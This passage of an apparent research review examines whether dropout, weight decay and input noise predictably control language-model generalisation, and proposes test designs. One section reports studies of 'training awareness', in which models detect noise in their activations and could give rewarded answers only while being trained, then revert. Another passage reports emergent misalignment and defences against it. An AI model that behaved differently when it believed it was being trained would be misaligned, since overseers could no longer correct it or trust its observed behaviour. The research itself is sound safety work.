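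Dropout can have side effects that a developer will miss without testing for them. When Wang and colleagues trained the smallest Qwen3 model on repeated computer code, ordinary dropout raised its average coding score from 29.0 to 30.7 but cut its score for following instructions from 42.4 to 13.5. The same dropout did less harm in the mathematical runs, where the instruction score fell from 44.3 to 35.5, and little harm to the larger models.

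Liu and colleagues released their pretrained models, so researchers could run a more direct test without any new pretraining. They could use the Pythia models to repeat Bau and Andreas's state-dropout experiment in transformers trained on natural text, with up to 1.4 billion parameters.

### The clash over weight decay

Weight decay helped in Gao and colleagues' repeated-data experiments but hurt performance on long inputs in Vasylenko and colleagues' experiments. A weight decay of 0.1, a common default, did not prevent overfitting over 120 passes through the data. Raising it to 0.5 improved average accuracy by 3.1 points.

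Weight decay also lowered scores on inputs no longer than the training texts. Vasylenko and colleagues trained small Mamba2 models on texts of 1K tokens and tested how well they could find one fact in a text. On 1K-token texts, the models scored 72.3 with weight decay and 91.2 without it. On 2K-token texts, they scored 30.5 with it and 50.6 without it. Models of this size varied a lot between runs on another task, so the exact gaps are uncertain.

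The two groups tested different conditions. Gao and colleagues used short benchmarks and never gave their models texts longer than those in training. Vasylenko and colleagues did not study heavily repeated data. Weight decay may also have different effects in the two settings. Elhoushi and colleagues cite research suggesting that, in large-scale pretraining, it mainly affects how optimisation proceeds rather than preventing overfitting.

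Another possible explanation, which nobody has tested, is that weight decay helps in one case and harms in the other because it shrinks weights that the training text does little to reinforce. Weights that store the details of one document are reinforced only when that document is repeated, so strong decay could remove them and reduce memorisation. Weights that would help with longer texts may get no reinforcement from short ones, in which case decay would remove them too.

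Dropout looks like the safer choice for a developer who has little data but needs a model to read long documents, since it helped in both settings when researchers placed it suitably. Its effect when both conditions apply is still uncertain. Vasylenko and colleagues trained their dropout models without weight decay, while Gao and colleagues used a default weight decay of 0.1.

Researchers could settle much of this by training models for many passes on the same few billion tokens, at several levels of weight decay, each with and without dropout. The models would use a position signal that allows longer texts, and each would be tested both on short benchmarks and at two to four times the training length. If stronger weight decay raises the short scores and lowers the long ones in the same models, developers face a trade-off. If it raises both, the harm that Vasylenko and colleagues found probably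 depends on training with mostly fresh text.

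## What it would take to control behaviour with these tools

None of the experiments described so far predicted the size of a shift on unfamiliar input before measuring it, so none fully tests control.

### Turning control into a specification

D'Amour and colleagues borrow the word *contract* for an explicit statement of how a model should behave, precise enough that a stress test could prove it false. "Handles odd words robustly" is too vague to test this way. The statements in the right-hand column below are specific enough, though their numbers are invented.

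| Requirement | Example |
|---|---|
| Target behaviour | The local predictor's share of the fitted mixture falls from 50% to 30% |
| Kind of OOD input | English news sentences cut off after a surprising last token |
| Measure | Weights of the local, global and unigram predictors, fitted to the model's output |
| Dose-response curve | The local share at several noise levels, some of them predicted in advance |
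| Repetition | At least five seeds at every noise level |
| Familiar input | Perplexity on ordinary news rises by no more than 1% |
| Other OOD behaviour | Scores on misspellings, medical text and long documents stay within stated limits |

The mixture includes the unigram predictor because token substitution can make a model rely less on all kinds of context, which looks like a shift towards the global predictor. The check on familiar input is needed because noise often makes performance worse there, as it did for SmolLM3 at its training length.

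The last row is the easiest to leave out. Noise affects the whole network, so a rate that produces the intended shift after a surprising word may also change how the model processes long documents, and nobody will notice without testing for it.

### A plan with 75 training runs

Suppose the engineer trains small transformers at every combination of five dropout rates (0, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3) and three substitution rates (0, 0.01 and 0.1). With five seeds for each of the 15 combinations, that makes 75 training runs. The plan includes low rates because, in theory, very light noise can change a model's behaviour almost as much as heavy noise. It combines the two techniques because they should have opposite effects, with state dropout making the model rely more on the last token and substitution making it rely more on earlier ones. If the engineer could balance one against the other, the two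 together would be much more useful than either alone.

To make a prediction, the engineer would fit a curve to the local shares of the 45 models with dropout rates of 0, 0.1 and 0.3, then write down the shares expected at 0.05 and 0.2 before training the 30 models with those rates. If the predictions miss by more than a tolerance chosen beforehand, the claim of control fails, even if every shift is in the right direction.

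Whether five seeds are enough depends on how much the runs vary. If the local share has a standard deviation of 0.05 between seeds, the average of five runs has a standard error of 0.05/√5, or 0.022. Two combinations would then have to differ by about 0.07 for chance to be an unlikely explanation. Because the design is crossed, each dropout rate appears in 15 runs. Comparing dropout rates by their averages over all 15 lowers the detectable difference to about 0.04, provided that dropout has the same effect at every substitution rate.

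The engineer will use only one model, so predicting an average isn't quite the same as controlling behaviour. With a standard deviation of 0.05, a setting that gives an average local share of exactly 0.30 still leaves about a third of individual models below 0.25 or above 0.35. A report on such a test should therefore state how many individual runs landed within the tolerance, as well as how close the average came to the target.

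Four side checks on each of the 14 noisy combinations make 56 comparisons, and at the usual 5% threshold nearly three of them would be false alarms by chance. It makes sense to repeat with new seeds any check that gives a positive result before accepting it.

The whole plan is practical only for small models. If the amount of training text grows in proportion to model size, the compute needed for a run grows roughly with the square of that size. All 75 runs with 100 million parameters would then together take about 1.2% as much compute as one run with 8 billion. A developer of a large model could instead vary the noise during a short phase of continual pretraining, as in the SmolLM3 experiments, but this would show only the effect of adding noise late in training.

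### How much the seed decides

The assumed standard deviation of 0.05 may be too low. Across the 100 copies of BERT that McCoy and colleagues trained, accuracy on sentences with subject and object swapped averaged 19%, with a standard deviation of 17 points. With that much variation and five seeds per setting, two settings would have to differ by about 25 points for the difference to be distinguishable from chance. Detecting a true difference of 10 points four times in five would take roughly 45 runs per setting.

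Accuracy on other kinds of sentence in the same test hardly varied between models. On passives, where "the senators were helped by the managers" does not imply that the senators helped the managers, none of the 100 models scored above 4%. The seed seems to determine how a model handles the swapped sentences, while something common to all the runs, in the data or in BERT itself, seems to cause the failure on passives. Where runs differ, several solutions fit the training data about equally well, and a weak penalty might be enough to determine which one a model learns, as in the two-cue example. Where every run makes the same mistake, light noise is less likely to help. An engineer could therefore train a few models without noise first, to see whether they differ on the unfamiliar inputs.

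McCoy's models may also fall into two groups instead of spreading evenly. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a later analysis of the 100 models, which found that those that handled word order relatively well and those that treated a sentence more like a bag of words lie in separate basins. A basin is a region of low loss in the space of possible weights, and the loss rises on the way from one to another. If noise works by sending more runs into the better basin, average performance could rise smoothly with the amount of noise even though each model is either good or bad. For example, raising the dropout rate might increase the share of good runs from 20% to 60%. A histogram of individual runs would show this split.

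McCoy and colleagues guessed that repeating BERT's pretraining for each run would increase the variation. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained a larger BERT five times and fine-tuned each copy 20 times on the same data. Accuracy on familiar sentence pairs stayed between 83.4% and 84.4%, but performance on the stress tests depended on the pretraining seed as well as the fine-tuning seed. A study that varies only the fine-tuning seed of one pretrained model will therefore understate the uncertainty.

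One remedy is to train several models and keep the best, but the result depends on which score is used to choose. In the same experiment, the rank correlation between accuracy on familiar inputs and accuracy on HANS, the test that includes the swapped sentences, was only 0.07. For misspelt sentences it was about 0.4. Picking the model with the best ordinary score would therefore have done almost nothing for accuracy on HANS and helped a little on misspelt sentences. The stress tests also correlated only weakly with one another, except for pairs designed to test the same thing, so a model chosen for its behaviour after surprising words could easily do poorly on long documents.

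Averaging the predictions of several models isn't a sure remedy either. D'Amour and colleagues point out that the average includes models that generalise badly, so it may do worse than one carefully chosen model.

### Do settings found on small models carry over?

The evidence on long texts gives some reasons for doubt. Fitted starting noise failed in the largest Mamba-2 model, and the best dropout rate for SmolLM3 was too high for Mamba-2.

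Chance variation can also change with model size. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) reports results from fine-tuning two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each on a paraphrase task. The standard deviation of the test error rate was 0.80 points for the smaller model and 2.24 for the larger. Much of the smaller model's variation came from the limited size of the test set, and correcting for that gave estimates of 0.21 and 2.08 points. The number of runs needed to detect a given effect grows with the square of the standard deviation, so on the uncorrected figures the larger model would need about eight times as many. These results cover only familiar inputs and one rather unstable fine-tuning task, and Fehlauer and colleagues saw the opposite in pretraining, where larger models that differed only in seed tended to agree more. Still, it is unsafe to plan an experiment on a large model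 around the variation seen in a small one.

The broadest study of whether noise settings transfer is mostly about images. In *Navigating Noise*, Ferianc, Bohdal and colleagues (2023) compared dropout, Gaussian noise on inputs, weights and activations, and about ten other methods. They tuned each method's settings over 50 trials on one dataset, then reused them on another dataset or in another network.

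Settings from one image-classification dataset usually worked well on another. Dropout settings gave solid improvements on familiar images from the new dataset but were less reliable on corrupted ones, where the networks' confidence often didn't match their accuracy. Settings for Gaussian input noise transferred less well. Reusing settings on a different network was harder than reusing them on a different dataset, and when the task was to predict numbers from tables of data, reused settings often increased the error. The best method also depended on the field, since image augmentation did best for images and dropout was among the best for text.

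Ferianc and colleagues also asked whether the noise that works best on familiar data works best on corrupted data. For error rates in image classification, the rankings of noise methods on the two kinds of data agreed closely, with an average Kendall correlation of 0.86 (1 means identical rankings and −1 means reversed ones). In a regression task on wine data, the correlation was −0.56, so a developer who chose a method for its results on familiar wines would tend to pick one that did badly on corrupted records.

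Their results on combined methods bear on the 75-run plan. Using two kinds of noise together, each at the setting that had worked best alone, improved the average ranking more than using three. Tuning the two jointly with the same 50 trials gave slightly worse results than combining their best individual settings. Fifty trials are apparently too few to find the best joint setting, so a grid of 15 may also be too small.

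The study includes two text datasets, but it tests transfer and corrupted input only on images and tables. For text, the natural next step is to run the plan at three sizes, such as 25, 50 and 100 million parameters, and use the trend to predict the dose-response curve at 400 million before training a model of that size. Small experiments can guide large ones if the curve keeps its shape and only shifts along the axis; otherwise, the developer will have to measure at full scale.

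### When the model can detect the noise

Noise is normally present only during training, so it could in principle serve as a signal to a network that it is being trained. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues at the research organisation LawZero tested whether four models with 8 to 32 billion parameters can detect such a signal.

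In one experiment, a model read two sentences, and its internal activations were disturbed during one of them with either dropout or Gaussian noise at every layer. The model was then asked which sentence had been disturbed. With strong enough noise, all four models tested were right at least about 80% of the time, and the two Qwen models reached 100%.

A model might give the right answer only because it tends to pick disturbed text, whatever the question. To check, the researchers disturbed one sentence in the same way but asked an easy question about the content, such as which sentence was about animals. A model that always chose the disturbed sentence would be right only half the time. Every model had a range of noise levels at which it could locate the disturbance and still answer more than 95% of the easy questions correctly. For Qwen3-32B, the dropout range was 0.14 to 0.58.

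Naming the kind of noise was much harder, and only Qwen3-32B showed signs of doing it without help. It answered "dropout" 99.2% of the time when the researchers applied the strongest dropout in its range, but it was heavily biased towards that word. With the strongest Gaussian noise, it answered "noise" only 15.5% of the time. Its average accuracy was therefore about 57%, compared with 50% for guessing. The trend is better evidence, since both figures rose as the disturbance got stronger. So is a version that used the words "masking" and "jitter", in which the bias was weaker and the model recognised strong Gaussian noise 89.6% of the time. Unrelated pairs of labels, such as "rotation" and "permutation", produced no such pattern.

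The models could also learn the distinction from examples in the prompt. After nine labelled pairs, Qwen3-32B averaged just over 70% accuracy. It learned less well when the researchers swapped the labels, which suggests that it already associated the words with the disturbances to some extent. Olmo3.1-32B seemed to learn the wrong distinction, applying the word "dropout" to whichever disturbance was stronger. According to their technical documentation, none of these models had been trained with either kind of noise.

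Fornasiere and colleagues call the possible problem *training awareness*, by analogy with evaluation awareness, in which a model recognises that it is being tested. They argue that when training rewards a different answer from the one a model would otherwise give, the model has an incentive to give the rewarded answer during training, because this avoids a correction to its weights. If the model could tell when training was over, it could then go back to the other answer, so good behaviour under dropout would be poor evidence of how it behaves without dropout.

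Using noise to control behaviour assumes that a tendency learned under noise persists when the noise is removed. But a network that can detect noise could instead learn a conditional rule, such as relying less on its recent input only when it detects noise in its activations. GameNGen was designed to learn this kind of rule, but it would not give an engineer a lasting shift in the balance between local and global context.

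The experiments leave a large gap between detecting noise and acting on it. The prompts told the models to expect a disturbance and included clean text to compare it with, whereas ordinary dropout affects a whole training text without warning. The models also had to answer without reasoning first, so the results may understate what they can do.

Fornasiere and colleagues consider the signal relatively easy to remove in practice, unlike the differences between tests and real use that cause evaluation awareness. That seems right, because developers choose the noise themselves. They can train without it, as many now do, or include clean training examples so that noise no longer marks training. Elhoushi and colleagues' schedule for layer dropout already provides a clean final stage, because the dropout fades to zero by the end of the run. It is not yet known whether a shift in behaviour produced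 by noise survives such a stage. The 75-run plan could answer this by testing each model before and after a short period of clean training.

### Targeted methods and what they need

Dropout and input noise affect a behaviour indirectly, through whichever cues they happen to damage. Several other methods target the behaviour or the cue directly.

The simplest way to stop a model from relying on a cue is to remove the cue from its inputs. D'Amour and colleagues studied recurrent networks that predict kidney injury from hospital records. Doctors order more blood tests, and at odd hours, for patients who worry them, so a network can learn from the timing of a test instead of its result. Fifteen networks with similar accuracy on ordinary data differed in how far their predictions moved when the researchers shifted the recorded times. In a preliminary experiment, a network trained without time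 stamps was just as accurate on ordinary data. Removing a cue predictably reduces the model's reliance on it to zero, but this only works if the model never needs the cue.

Changing the labels on selected training examples gives finer control. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) hypothesise that fine-tuning a language model on questions beyond its knowledge teaches it a blind guess, which is the single distribution of answers that gives the lowest average loss over those questions. They expect the model to fall back on that guess when it meets other unfamiliar questions.

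An experiment on Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters tested whether a model's predictions on unfamiliar questions approach the distribution of answers it saw for unfamiliar questions in training. The questions were multiple choice, with answers A to D. In one training set, the correct answers to unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over the four letters. In another, half were B and half were C. As test questions became less familiar, the model trained on the first set approached an even spread of predictions, and the model trained on the second approached half B and half C, as predicted.

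With trivia questions, the researchers relabelled the unfamiliar training examples "I don't know". The resulting model gave that answer more often as questions became less familiar, while a model trained on the true answers gave more wrong ones. A third model had just as many "I don't know" labels in its training data, but they weren't concentrated on the unfamiliar questions, and it said "I don't know" about as often on familiar questions as on unfamiliar ones. The effect therefore depended on which questions had the labels, not only on how many there were.

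The same idea works with rewards. In another experiment, a correct answer earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 3. If the model is right with probability p, its average score for answering is 2p − 3(1 − p), or 5p − 3, which is −1.75 for a random guess among four letters. The model guessed on unfamiliar questions when declining to answer also lost 3 points, which made guessing the better choice, but it declined when doing so scored 0. The formula suggests that the score for declining, r, could also set how cautious the model is. An ideal model answers only when p is above (r + 3)/5, so the threshold is 0.6 for r = 0 and 0.4 for r = −1. Kang and colleagues tried only r = −3 and r = 0 in these experiments, and a real model's estimate of p will be imperfect.

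This method comes closer to control, as specified above, than anything in the literature on dropout. It specifies the behaviour and the kind of unfamiliar input, includes a measure of unfamiliarity, and predicts what the model will do on such inputs. Some requirements remain unmet. The error bars for the multiple-choice experiment show variation between test questions, not between training runs, and the inputs are unfamiliar only in content, since the questions look like those used in fine-tuning. Developers must also be able to find questions that the model can't answer. For trivia, the researchers sampled 12 answers to each question from the pretrained model and counted the wrong ones.

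Concept ablation fine-tuning doesn't need new labels. Casademunt, Juang and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*, look for directions in a model's activations that correspond to unwanted concepts and remove them while fine-tuning takes place. If d is such a direction, scaled to length 1, the network replaces each activation vector h by

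h − (h·d)d,

which leaves everything except the component along d. For example, removing the direction (1, 0) turns (3, 4) into (0, 4). Fine-tuning then can't reduce the loss by making use of that concept. The method resembles dropout, except that the researchers choose what to remove.

One test involved emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad example makes it behave badly in general. A model trained to write insecure code, for instance, may start giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Ablating the chosen concepts reduced misaligned answers about tenfold without making the model worse at the training task. This requires interpretability work, because someone has to find the right directions and understand them well enough to know which to remove.

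*In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) examines four methods for the same problem: penalising departures from a safe model's predictions, penalising departures from its internal activations, projecting the weight changes onto a subspace considered safe, and mixing in a small proportion of ordinary, harmless training examples. The first two are regularisers, broadly like weight decay, but they pull the model towards the safe model instead of pulling its weights towards zero. They require a safe model to begin with, and a strong penalty may also obstruct legitimate fine-tuning that needs a large change.

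The method most like a control knob acts after training. In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when a prompt contradicts a model's knowledge, for example by stating that Paris is in England. They fine-tuned models to answer from either the prompt or prior knowledge, as instructed, and found a single direction in one layer that determines which source the model uses. Changing the value along that direction switches the answer, and the same direction worked in related models that had not been fine-tuned on the task. Choosing between prompt and prior knowledge is similar, though not identical, to choosing between local and global context, and the engineer can make this choice separately for each question, whereas a dropout rate is fixed once training ends.

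| Method | What the developer needs | What it achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting a cue | A cue that the model can do without | No reliance on time stamps, same ordinary accuracy |
| Labels on unfamiliar examples | A way to find unfamiliar examples | Predictions approached the chosen distribution |
| Concept ablation | Interpretable directions inside the model | About a tenfold drop in misaligned answers |
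| Adjustable direction | Paired examples, access to activations | A switch between prompt and prior knowledge |
| Extra dropout | A dropout rate | Small or moderate shifts, with varying side effects |

### The case for untargeted noise

The entry in the last row is short because dropout needs no labelled examples of the unwanted behaviour, no list of cues and no understanding of the model's internals. This is the best argument for using it. *Measuring and Reducing Gendered Correlations in Pre-trained Models* (Webster, Wang and colleagues, 2020) compared dropout directly with a targeted method.

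Researchers tried two ways to stop BERT from using gender as a clue to profession. One of their tests measures whether a model links "she" more strongly to professions in which more women work. A correlation of zero means that it does not. The targeted method, counterfactual data augmentation, adds copies of training sentences with the gendered words swapped, so that "the man who pioneered the church" also appears as "the woman who pioneered the church". The untargeted method was to train the public model for another 100,000 steps with more dropout, raising the rate from 0.10 to 0.15 on attention weights and to 0.20 on hidden activations.

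| Measure, BERT Large | Public model | More dropout | Swapped words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender correlation, pronouns | 0.37 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Gender correlation, sentence similarity | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.06 |
| Gendered completions, by first name | 3.4 | 0.7 | 3.1 |
| Accuracy, pronouns | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Accuracy, sentence similarity | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.89 |

The third row shows the number of words that the model filled in significantly more often for one gender, averaged over sentence templates. Swapping words hardly changed this number when the sentences contained first names, because the list of swapped words didn't include names. Dropout doesn't rely on a list, and it reduced the number by about 80%. The extra training with dropout took 3.5 hours, while training BERT from scratch with swapped words took 36 hours on the same hardware.

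The lower rows show that dropout reduced accuracy on pronouns by five points. Accuracy on sentence similarity also fell on average, but varied widely between restarts. *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques* (2021) later compared five such methods, including both of these, and found that they tend to make a model worse at language modelling.

The experiment has several common weaknesses as a test of control. Webster and colleagues tried three values for each of the two dropout rates but reported only the combination with the lowest correlations, so readers can't see how the effect changes with the rates. They repeated the fine-tuning five times, but not the pretraining. Some of the change could also come from the 100,000 extra training steps, which the public model didn't receive. In ALBERT, a related model normally trained without dropout, a rate of 0.05 reduced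 the correlations on pronouns and similarity with almost no loss of accuracy, but slightly increased the number of gendered completions.

A targeted method such as word swapping can also affect inputs it doesn't target, though much less strongly. When the researchers swapped only first names beginning with A to M, choosing the replacement's gender at random, gendered completions fell from 3.9 to 1.2 for those names and from 2.5 to 2.0 for names beginning with N to Z.

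For behaviours that a developer can describe and find examples of, the targeted methods have stronger evidence and usually smaller side effects. Noise has the advantage with faults that nobody has listed, such as the one involving first names in Webster's experiment. But a developer can't write a contract for a fault that nobody has thought of, so this advantage falls outside the specification's definition of control. A developer can estimate how much noise protects against such faults by choosing a noise level using one set of stress tests, then measuring its effect on tests that weren't used to choose it.
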